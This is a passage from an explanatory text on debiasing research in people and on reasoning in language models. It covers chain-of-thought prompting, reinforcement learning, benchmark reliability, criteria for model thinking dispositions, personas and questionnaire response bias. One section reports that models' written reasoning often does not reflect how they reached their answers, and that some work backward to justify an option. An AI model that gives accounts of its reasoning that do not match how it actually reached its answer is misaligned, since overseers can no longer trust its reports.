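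A general instruction to reason well may fail because it doesn't tell people what to do. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested a more specific instruction in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Each experiment asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. For others, either the instructions told them to consider the opposite possibility or the materials made it more noticeable. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did.

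Carla, for example, already thinks she is fair about nuclear power, so she sees nothing to change if a friend asks her to be fair. But she can act on a more specific question, such as whether she would trust a study's methods just as much if its results had gone against her. People like her may be willing and able to judge evidence evenly but fail to notice when they aren't doing so. Perkins and colleagues would call this a lack of sensitivity to occasion.

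Later research supports the technique, though not uniformly. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (2025) reports that a prompt to think in opposites helped people discover a hidden rule for number sequences, a task on which people often get stuck because they try only sequences that fit their first guess. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), considering the opposite reduced the influence of a high earlier number on some judgments of a supplier by about .3 standard deviations, but had no clear effect on others. The reductions were statistically significant only on one-sided tests.

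People can also follow such an instruction without thinking differently. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment on police investigations in which some participants were told to look for evidence against a scenario. When they proposed steps that could disprove it, they may just have been repeating the instructions. The paper counters that participants also proposed kinds of steps that their own instructions had not mentioned. This is some evidence that their approach changed more broadly, but it doesn't show how they would handle their next case.

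Another method is to make people answer to others for their decisions. Axt and To (2024) write in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* that this may work by making people more self-critical. They cite a study in which people who were held accountable favored their own group less when dividing resources. But an audience also gives people a reason to say what it wants to hear. A manager who has to defend a hiring decision may weigh the candidates more carefully, or may choose the one who is easiest to defend.

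### Images and hard-to-read fonts

Psychologists once thought much subtler cues could make people reflect. In a 2012 experiment by Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan, 57 people looked at pictures of either Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker* or an ancient statue of a discus thrower, then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. The average rating was 41 after *The Thinker* and 62 after the discus thrower, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations.

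*Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)* (Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with about 950 people at three colleges and online. The difference was .07 standard deviations in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. The same participants showed the expected error in a well-established experiment about dice, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the failure to replicate.

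The original result was also implausibly large. In a test with 40 people, Gervais and Norenzayan found that the pictures of *The Thinker* improved logical reasoning by .86 standard deviations. Sanchez and colleagues cite a correlation of −.18 between analytic thinking and religious belief. Even if this correlation arose entirely because analytic thinking reduces belief, that improvement should lower belief by only about .86 × .18 = .15 standard deviations. A later test with 247 people found that the pictures had almost no effect on CRT scores (−.04), so they probably didn't make people more reflective.

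Other experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Sanchez and colleagues mention a successful replication with Turkish students of a different priming experiment from the 2012 paper. But *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries* (2025) found no sign that answering the CRT first made people report less belief in God.

Hard-to-read fonts have a similar history. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues gave the CRT to 40 Princeton students. Those who read it in a clear font solved an average of 1.90 of the three problems, while those who read it in a faint, awkward font solved 2.45. Alter and colleagues suggested that people thought harder because they mistook difficulty in reading the problems for difficulty in solving them.

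*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled this experiment with 16 replications, covering 7,367 people in total. Average scores were 1.43 with the clear font and 1.42 with the awkward one. The original effect had come entirely from one problem, about machines making widgets, which 4 of the 20 students with the clear font solved, compared with 16 of the 20 with the awkward font. Half of 300 other Princeton students had solved it, so the clear-font group's low score was probably due to chance.

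Meyer and colleagues found no font effect among Yale undergraduates, or at any level of performance on a short intelligence test, although supporters of the effect suggested that it occurs only in able people. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, also found no benefit, regardless of people's numeracy. In Meyer and colleagues' study, the awkward font did slow people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, but they may have spent the extra time reading.

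### Slow thinking without the right rule

Time to reflect is not enough for someone like Ana, who has never learned the conjunction rule. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) separated this lack of knowledge from a lack of reflection in an experiment with 1,706 American online workers.

Lawson and colleagues first tested whether people knew six statistical rules, using problems without a strongly tempting wrong answer. One problem, on the conjunction rule, said that Sally owns a car and asked people to rank three possibilities by likelihood: that it has Bluetooth speakers, that it is green, and that it is green with Bluetooth speakers. Nothing about Sally makes the combination attractive, so people who don't rank it as least likely probably have little grasp of the rule. At least a day later, the same people answered 12 harder problems that required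 the same six rules but had tempting wrong answers. They were randomly assigned to think fast, think slowly, think fast and then slowly, earn money for accuracy, or work as they normally would.

Thinking fast clearly made answers worse. Incentives helped a little, and the evidence that thinking slowly helped was inconclusive. The fast and slow groups differed about as much as people whose CRT scores were one point apart.

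People who knew the rule for a particular problem were more likely to solve it, even after accounting for their knowledge of the other rules. This knowledge also interacted with individual differences in reflection and numeracy, in a pattern consistent with reflection being most useful to people who know the relevant rule. Klaczynski's smaller study had broadly similar results. However, Lawson and colleagues measured people's knowledge of the rules and did not assign it, so some of its apparent benefit could come from other advantages those people have.

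Very large rewards produced similar results. Lawson and colleagues describe an experiment in Nairobi by Benjamin Enke and others, who offered people about a month's salary for correct answers. Participants took much longer, but on five of six tasks they solved hardly any more problems. On the sixth, the CRT, the share of correct answers rose from about 35% to 48%. Most people know enough arithmetic to solve at least one CRT problem, so extra effort could help.

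### What a successful prompt reveals about ability

If Ben corrects his answer after a prompt that contains no information about the problem, he must already have had the knowledge he needed. But most errors remain even after strong attempts to make people reflect, so we can't conclude from Ben's case that most people who reason badly have the ability and lack only the inclination.

In Nairobi, an incentive of a month's salary reduced the share of wrong answers on the CRT by a fifth, from 65% to 52%. In the adversarial collaboration on the CRT, people who learned which of their answers were wrong corrected 23% of them. In two of the font experiments, researchers told 5,325 people that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again, and only 2,145 (40%) then had all three problems right. The full training in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment did better, with about a third fewer errors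 than in the control groups. But training can add knowledge, so the errors it prevented may not all have come from a lack of inclination to reflect.

People who keep making an error despite instructions or incentives don't necessarily lack the ability to avoid it. Someone who is certain that the ball costs 10 cents may think hard when offered a month's salary for the right answer and still find nothing to correct. Telling people that their answer is wrong rules out that explanation, but they may still be too tired or bored to try again. The number of people who still make the error is therefore a rough upper limit on how many lack the ability, and the number who correct it after an uninformative prompt is a lower limit on how many had it.

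Higher scores under pressure also don't show that a test measures disposition. Białek (2023), in *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, cites evidence that financial incentives can raise intelligence test scores by .64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points, yet few people would conclude that intelligence is merely an inclination to think. Białek points out that extra motivation can raise a score while the underlying trait stays the same.

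Repeated practice does not always supply the missing understanding either. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers a switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times out of three, because the first choice is wrong that often. Białek describes an experiment in which people played 80 rounds and, even in the later ones, switched only slightly more than half the time, despite plenty of evidence that switching won more often.

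### Training that people use weeks later

Training with a delayed test gives better evidence of a learned skill. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) followed people over time in two experiments and found that a single training session had medium to large effects. One method, a computer game about finding a missing neighbor, reduced three biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. Some of the benefit remained three months later. But the follow-up surveys measured the same biases, so they reminded participants of what they had learned.

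Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed that reminder in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Business students at HEC Paris volunteered to play the game, which takes about 90 minutes. Players make decisions that are prone to confirmation bias, get feedback on how biased they were, and practice looking for evidence that could prove them wrong. In one exercise, a cake made with honey has turned out well, and players learn to test whether the honey was responsible by baking another cake without it.

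The students also had to solve a business case in one of their classes, and nobody connected it with the game. In the case, they ran a racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. Sellier and colleagues modeled it on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed and seemed inconclusive. Students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold.

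Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Trained students were about 19% less likely to make the worse choice. (Some copies of the paper's abstract give 29%, which doesn't match these rates.) Trained students also made fewer arguments for racing and were less confident in their decisions.

The students chose their own training sessions, so more careful students may have come earlier. Trained students scored slightly higher on the CRT, 2.44 against 2.18. The effect of training remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for CRT scores, grades and other differences. It was also at least as large among the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case, who should have differed little in eagerness. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

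The study by Sellier and colleagues gives good evidence that the skill transferred to a new problem within two weeks, but weak evidence that it lasted longer. Among students trained 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 trained six or seven weeks before. The researchers found no significant difference between these two groups and treat this as evidence that the benefit lasted. But the 63.2% rate is only nine percentage points below the rate for untrained students, and with so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from a benefit of about 24 points to a harm of about 6.

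The students seem to have learned and transferred a fairly specific habit of looking for evidence against a plan, rather than a general tendency to reflect more. Training predicted who chose to race, but CRT scores did not. Trained students did have higher CRT scores, which could be a sign of a broader effect or of a difference that existed before the training.

### Why a lasting disposition is hard to demonstrate

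*Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (2015) observes that most studies of such methods measure immediate changes and rarely assess long-term effects. But testing people after a long delay would not be enough to show that they had become more reflective. If Ana learns the conjunction rule in March and solves the Linda problem in September, she has remembered the rule, but she may be no more inclined to think than she was before.

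Researchers could rule out new knowledge as the cause of any improvement by randomly assigning people to a training program and testing them only on problems they all already know how to solve. To show that the program had changed a disposition, they would also have to observe how people later behave, unprompted, in situations unlike those in the program. A questionnaire can't replace this observation, because a program that promotes open-mindedness can teach people which answers sound open-minded. In Isler and Yilmaz's study, participants felt more reflective after a single instruction but reasoned no better.

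Observing people on many occasions is also expensive. Suppose a program raises people's average carefulness by 0.3 standard deviations, and carefulness on any two occasions correlates .2. On a single occasion, the trained group would be ahead by only

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{.2} \approx 0.13$$

standard deviations. Researchers would need about 870 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they averaged each person's behavior over 20 occasions, the difference would be about 0.27, and 210 people in each group would be enough. But they would then have to observe 420 people 20 times each, in varied situations and without reminding them of the training. The Paris students faced one decision.

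## Step-by-step prompting and trained reasoning in language models

Telling people to rely on reason did not improve their answers in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, but a similar request once greatly improved the answers of language models. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave an OpenAI model arithmetic word problems and began its answers with "Let's think step by step." The share of problems it solved rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

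Researchers call this step-by-step or chain-of-thought prompting, and the written reasoning a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had introduced the technique a few months earlier, using prompts that contained solved problems. One test problem asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved problems showed only answers. When they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

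### How written steps change an answer

A model produces each token with a fixed amount of computation. If it answers the apple problem immediately, it has to get from the question to "9" within that amount. If it first writes "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 becomes part of the context, and the model only has to add 6. Writing out the steps therefore lets the model use more computation to reach the answer, and it stores intermediate results as a notepad does for a person. Asking a model to think step by step probably helps because worked solutions often follow such phrases in its training text.

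Wei and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone could explain the benefit of step-by-step prompting by having models write a row of dots before answering. The models did no better than when they answered directly. Writing the reasoning after the answer did not help either, so the benefit seems to depend on what the steps contain and on writing them first. Step-by-step prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly.

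The wording also made a large difference. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, "Let's think" alone raised accuracy to only 57.5%. The prompt "Don't think. Just feel." left it at 18.8%, about the same as no request, presumably because the model wasn't writing out reasoning to begin with.

### Tempting problems for models

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) uses 150 new problems modeled on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), because models had probably seen the originals during training. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, and the tempting one is 30. The table compares 455 people with three OpenAI models.

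| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to answer briefly without explaining | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Asking GPT-3 to use algebra made it much less likely to give the tempting answer, but other mistakes replaced more than half of those answers. Similarly, a person may reject 10 cents as the price of the ball and then get the sum wrong.

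The two ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning without being asked. But ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the problems when told not to, so written reasoning explains only a small part of its success. Hagendorff and colleagues think these models had learned to produce the right answer immediately. In support, they found that GPT-3's accuracy on problems like the one about bats rose from 12% to 92% after it was shown seven others of the same type with their solutions. The answer to these problems is always one day less than the total, so a model that picks up the pattern can answer correctly without anything resembling reflection, as can a person who remembers the bat-and-ball problem.

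### Which tasks benefit

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between step-by-step and direct answers from 110 papers. Step-by-step answers raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as following a list of instructions), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with step-by-step answers and 56.1% with direct ones.

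Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models gave similar results. On a broad collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the improvement from step-by-step prompting came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. They also separated planning a solution, such as turning a problem into equations, from carrying it out. Written steps helped mainly with carrying it out, and a conventional equation-solving program did that part better. This suggests that the models benefited mostly from having somewhere to keep intermediate results.

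More recent models show a similar pattern on verbal questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 practice questions for the American law school admission test, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning added 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude. These models already answer most questions correctly, so a gain of three points can remove about half of their remaining errors. Claude gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning but only 0.2 on reading comprehension.

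### Training that rewards correct answers

Developers have since made written reasoning a default through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. If attempts in which the model checks its work succeed more often, checking becomes more common, even if nobody tells the model to do it.

Suppose that a model checks its work in 10% of its attempts, and that it succeeds in 60% of those and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will have 60 successes with checking and 180 without, so 25% of its successes include checking. If training made the model imitate its successes exactly, checking would rise from 10% to 25% in one round, then to 50% and 75% in the next two. Real training is less direct. A model that never checked its work also couldn't learn to do so this way, because it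 would have no successful attempts with checking to imitate.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found this limit in practice in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same training Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Even before training, Qwen often checked its results and backtracked from approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either.

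Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama examples of checking and backtracking before reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked equally well, but meaningless text of the same length did not help. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning to check and backtrack, rather than from seeing correct solutions or practicing long answers.

Reinforcement learning strengthened only the behaviors that were useful in the game. When Llama had also seen examples of setting subgoals and working backward from the target, training reduced both behaviors. Late in training, Qwen largely stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another. These results come from two small models and one number game, so they are better evidence of how training can make checking routine than of how widely a model will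 then check its work.

### Why the request matters less

Many models now reason even when asked not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 models for a final answer without any working. On two sets of mathematics problems, 43% of the answers were longer than 16 tokens, and about two-thirds of these long answers contained a real reasoning step. Harder questions got long answers more often. Even when told not to show working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers about a third of the time.

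Step-by-step prompting can appear to help less than reasoning does, because a model may reason even when asked only for an answer. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, with its separate reasoning mode switched off. Asking it to reason step by step improved its accuracy on mathematics problems by only 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone. But the model still wrote long answers to 79% of the problems when asked for the answer alone. When the researchers instead began its answer for it and cut it off after a few words, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 16.0 points.

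Someone deciding whether to add the request to a prompt can expect a gain of about 2.7 points, while 16.0 is closer to what the written reasoning contributes. The 16.0 figure may be too high, because cutting a model off, like hurrying a person, may make it do worse than it normally would.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that step-by-step prompting may hinder a model, because a prescribed way of reasoning can conflict with the one the model has learned. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers reason by default and that users can no longer switch this off.

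### When reasoning does not help

People do worse on some tasks when they put their thinking into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu and colleagues used such tasks to find out when reasoning also harms models' performance. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes three: judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar, recognizing a face among faces with similar descriptions, and learning categories that have exceptions. Step-by-step reasoning made models less accurate on all three. A plausible explanation is that the relevant patterns are hard to state, so a written rule can be worse than an immediate judgment.

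Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct first answer. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant but hurt on some questions about everyday physics. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of this research, accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

That pattern resembles the inverted U that Stanovich and Toplak describe for people, but it is weak evidence that long reasoning causes errors. Models tend to write more about harder questions, so their longest answers would contain more mistakes even if length did no harm. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) offers better evidence, because limiting the length of the reasoning reduced failures on questions about what other people know or believe.

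On other tasks, such as judging evidence, reasoning does little to correct errors. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much different sources influenced four models, with reasoning on and off. In both cases, sources with specious numbers influenced the models about as much as sources with a plausible method.

### Best and dependable performance

A model that can solve a problem may not solve it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four similar questions, and each model attempted every question six times. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But when a group counted only if the model got all four questions right on four tries each, their average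 fell to 86%.

This stricter score punishes mistakes heavily. If a model answers a question correctly on five of six attempts, the chance that four attempts picked at random are all correct is

$$\binom{5}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4} = \frac{5}{15} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Kelly and colleagues multiply these chances across the four questions in a group. A single mistake in 24 attempts therefore lowers the group's score from 100% to 33%.

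A low score can come from consistent errors as well as erratic ones. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single tries right and scored 92.4% on the strict measure. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. If they had been random lapses, it would have scored only about 0.978<sup>16</sup>, or 70%, on the strict measure. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

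Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying capability. They base this on the models solving almost every group at least once in 16 attempts. But a model can meet that standard while always failing one of the four questions. It may be unable to count the objects in that question's picture, even though it can evidently count them in most pictures.

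Extra reasoning made some models much more dependable, mainly on text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Gemini 4 Neon used about twelve times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, and did no better overall. Misreading images caused 73% of wrong answers, and a model that has misread an image may reason from the wrong facts. Another 8% of wrong answers resembled errors on the CRT, because the model either missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise.

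The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions, because its designers kept only questions that at least one model had missed. People who tried one question from each group, without calculators or other tools, were right 90.8% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not ask them to repeat questions or answer all four versions, so we don't know whether people would be more consistent than the best models.

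### How far the comparison with people holds

A request can get a model to use a capacity it wasn't using, just as a prompt can get Ben to do so on the Linda problem. "Let's think step by step" contains no information about the particular problem being solved, so if adding it lets a model solve that problem, the model must already have had the necessary knowledge.

Hagendorff and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, when the church is in Barcelona. If GPT-3 answered "Antoni Gaudí", they asked it separately where the church was, and counted the first answer as an error only if the second was correct. GPT-3 made this kind of error on 72% of the questions and pointed out the false assumption in 18%. When they added "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions," it pointed out the false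 assumption in 54%. These questions need no calculation, so a lack of working space is unlikely to explain the original errors. The instruction specifies what kind of mistake to look for, which makes it more like telling people to consider the opposite than like telling them to reflect.

The comparison is less convincing for arithmetic. If Irene, the accountant, has two seconds to work out 47 × 86, she will probably get it wrong. With pencil and paper she will get 4,042, but nobody would say that the paper made her more reflective. A model that has to answer in a few tokens is in much the same position. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to work through the problem and also gives it space to do so. Since the benefits are largest in mathematics and symbolic tasks, this space probably explains much of the improvement, including the rise from 17.7% to 78.7%. That rise is therefore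 poor evidence that the model had lacked a disposition to reason.

Written reasoning may also fail to show what produced an answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites research in which models' answers often did not come from the reasoning they wrote. *To Think or Not To Think* found that models given several options often worked backward to justify one of them. The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* included 132 failures to carry out simple procedures on text, mostly by small models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

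Models' explanations of their reasoning can be inaccurate, as people's can, but researchers can test a model's more directly by deleting a step, changing it or moving it after the answer, and seeing whether the answer changes. Wei and colleagues' experiments of this kind are good evidence that written steps generally matter in arithmetic, but they do not establish that any particular sentence, such as "let me check that", affected the answer.

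## What would count as a thinking disposition in a language model

A model may write "let me check that" without checking anything, or check its work only when asked. Nobody has settled whether models have an inner life, so we need criteria for thinking dispositions that don't depend on the answer. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) takes this approach by defining belief functionally. A model believes something to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps explain and predict its behavior. Dispositions can be defined just as modestly, since even the pane of glass in Ryle's example has a disposition, brittleness, without having an inner life.

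### Five criteria

It is reasonable to credit a language model with a thinking disposition if it shows a pattern of behavior that meets five criteria:

1. The pattern lies in how the model handles evidence or uncertainty, and not just in its wording.
2. It appears without anyone requesting it.
3. It recurs across unlike tasks and contexts.
4. Differences in capability do not explain it.
5. It helps predict what the model will do in new situations.

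Suppose a company gives a model forty files and asks it to recommend one of three suppliers. One file contains a complaint that the cheapest supplier often delivers late. If the model handles evidence well, the complaint should lower its confidence in that supplier. A closing remark that "other factors may be relevant" doesn't show that the model used the complaint, because it could add that remark whatever the files contained. Researchers can test whether the complaint had an effect by deleting it and seeing whether the recommendation or the stated confidence changes.

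Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) requires both responding to evidence and giving better arguments more weight. *MillStone* (2025), a test of models on disputed issues, counts a model as open-minded on an issue if different sets of arguments lead it to take different stances. By that definition, a model that always sided with the longest argument would be open-minded. A good test of AOT would therefore include weak arguments that should leave the model's stance unchanged.

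The company's request doesn't mention complaints. If the company had told the model to look for reasons to reject each supplier, finding the complaint would show what the model can do, which is closer to maximal than to typical performance. A request can also be implicit. A model that has seen many versions of the bat-and-ball problem in training may treat the format as a sign to look for a trap.

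To find out whether the pattern recurs, researchers need tasks that have little in common with choosing a supplier. The model might be debugging a program whose error log contains a line that its diagnosis can't explain, or answering a patient who mentions a symptom that doesn't fit. Running the supplier task 100 times would give an accurate rate for that task only. The pattern needn't be perfectly consistent, since people's behavior in unlike situations often correlates at only .2 or .3, which is enough for a stable average across many situations.

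A model's disposition is hard to separate from its capability. Suppose researchers plant one piece of contrary evidence in each of 100 tasks. When told to look for it, model A uses it in 90 tasks and model B in 45. Without that instruction, both use it in 36. A therefore uses 40% of the evidence it can use, while B uses 80%, so B has the stronger disposition to use contrary evidence even though A is more capable. This calculation assumes that the instruction brings out everything a model can do, which may not be true.

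Calling a model open-minded is useful if it helps researchers predict what the model will do in other situations. If they call it open-minded because it took a complaint into account, they can't then use its open-mindedness to explain why it did so. But if the label helps them predict how the model will treat an odd line in an error log, and they couldn't predict this as well from its capability test scores alone, they have learned something. Psychologists call this incremental validity when they study people.

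### What bears the disposition

A thinking disposition has to belong to something, and "the model" can mean several things. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of these would have the mind if language models had minds. Their candidates include the model as defined by its weights, the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the character it plays. The same question applies to thinking dispositions, although they require much less than a mind.

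The weights are the obvious place to locate a thinking disposition because they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers objects that a model behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. This is a serious objection to treating the weights as a single mind with settled beliefs and desires, but a weaker one to attributing a single disposition to them, because a model might neglect contrary evidence whether it was playing a doctor or a pirate.

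It is less natural to attribute a thinking disposition to a single conversation, which may be too short to show a lasting tendency. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which continues even if the service switches models mid-conversation. But the new model may treat evidence quite differently given the same transcript, so anyone predicting the rest of the conversation needs to know about the switch.

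The character a model plays is a more serious alternative to the weights as the thing that has a thinking disposition. Beckmann and Butlin define personas as "stable, reidentifiable dispositional profiles" that people can interpret as characters. They describe the persona selection model, a theory by Marks and colleagues in which pre-training teaches a model to play many characters and post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. On this view, careful handling of evidence could be a trait of the assistant that disappears when the model plays another character.

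Some evidence supports the idea that the assistant is a distinct character. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and compared the internal activity each role produced. In one model, Gemma 2 27B, 4 dimensions captured 70% of the variation between roles, but it took 8 and 19 in the other two. In all three, the most important dimension ran from assistant-like roles, such as librarian and teacher, to roles such as ghost and demon.

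The character a model plays may also affect more than its wording. Lampinen and colleagues, whom Beckmann and Butlin cite, found that an internal signal tracking whether a model represents a claim as true depended on which character the model was playing. But a model might play a character without sharing its opinions, as an actor can. Chalmers similarly separates acting out a character from actually realizing it, a difference that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) sets out to test.

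Different dispositions can belong to different things, and researchers can find out which by changing one thing at a time and seeing when the pattern of behavior disappears. If it persists across new prompts and new characters, it belongs to the weights. If it persists across new users and topics but disappears when the model plays a different character, it belongs to the assistant character. If deleting a sentence from the instructions removes it, it belongs to the model together with those instructions.

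### Open-minded on request

Companies usually give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, that apply to every conversation in their product. A model might weigh contrary evidence well when its system prompt tells it to be open-minded, and ignore such evidence otherwise.

*The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) assigned models different levels of open-mindedness and asked them whether they had changed their belief after reading a counterargument. Models assigned a higher level changed their beliefs more often and scored higher on an open-mindedness questionnaire, so the assigned level affected behavior as well as self-description. However, how often a model changes its belief is a poor measure of fairness, because a gullible model would change its belief most often.

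The imagined model meets the first criterion because it handles evidence better. It may do so across very different conversations, and anyone who knows the system prompt can predict that it will. But it handles evidence better only when asked. Its weights give it the capacity for open-minded thinking and a tendency to follow instructions, but neither is a disposition to think open-mindedly.

The product as a whole has a better claim to the disposition. Its users get open-mindedness without asking for it, for as long as the company keeps the instruction. Similarly, Irene and her phone together are fairly careful while its prompt is on, and someone who receives her articles may not care whether she or the phone deserves the credit. Her employer should care, because she won't have the prompt at work. For the same reason, someone who builds a new product on the same model can't count on it being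 as open-minded as the old one.

### Giving models human questionnaires

Testing all five criteria takes a lot of work, so many researchers instead give models questionnaires written for people. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, included scales of AOT and need for cognition in a large set of rationality tests. They compared each model's average scores with human scores. DeepSeek and two Qwen models scored slightly above people on need for cognition, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the models differ in their motivation to do demanding thinking. They also conclude, partly from the AOT scores, that advanced models prefer rational thinking.

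Even in people, scales of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) mostly measure whether someone endorses a norm. On the same questionnaires, every model except GPT-4 rated itself as more inclined to intuitive thinking than people rate themselves, although the models also reported a preference for rational thinking. Someone can value both kinds of thinking, but a general tendency to agree with statements would produce the same answers.

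*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, argues that a model's plausible answers to a scale validated for people don't show that the scale is valid for the model. The items may appear word for word in the model's training text, and small changes in format can greatly change its answers. In one study Lin describes, changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences previously reported for GPT models. In another, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

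### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much such answers depend on response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of a scale or pick one labeled option regardless of the question. They gave 56 post-trained models 24 measures of willingness to take risks and a 300-item personality questionnaire that almost 21,000 people had answered. Forty-six of the models had publicly available weights, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. In the main test, the models answered each item in a fresh conversation, without being asked to play a character.

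The method relies on items that point in opposite directions. "I worry about things" is a forward item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. An anxious person will tend to agree with the first and disagree with the second, while a respondent who favors high numbers will agree with both. The response model is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where *x<sub>ij</sub>* is respondent *i*'s answer to item *j* and *m* is the midpoint of the scale. The respondent's trait is *θ<sub>i</sub>*, their response bias is *b<sub>i</sub>*, and *ε<sub>ij</sub>* is random error. The sign *k<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one.

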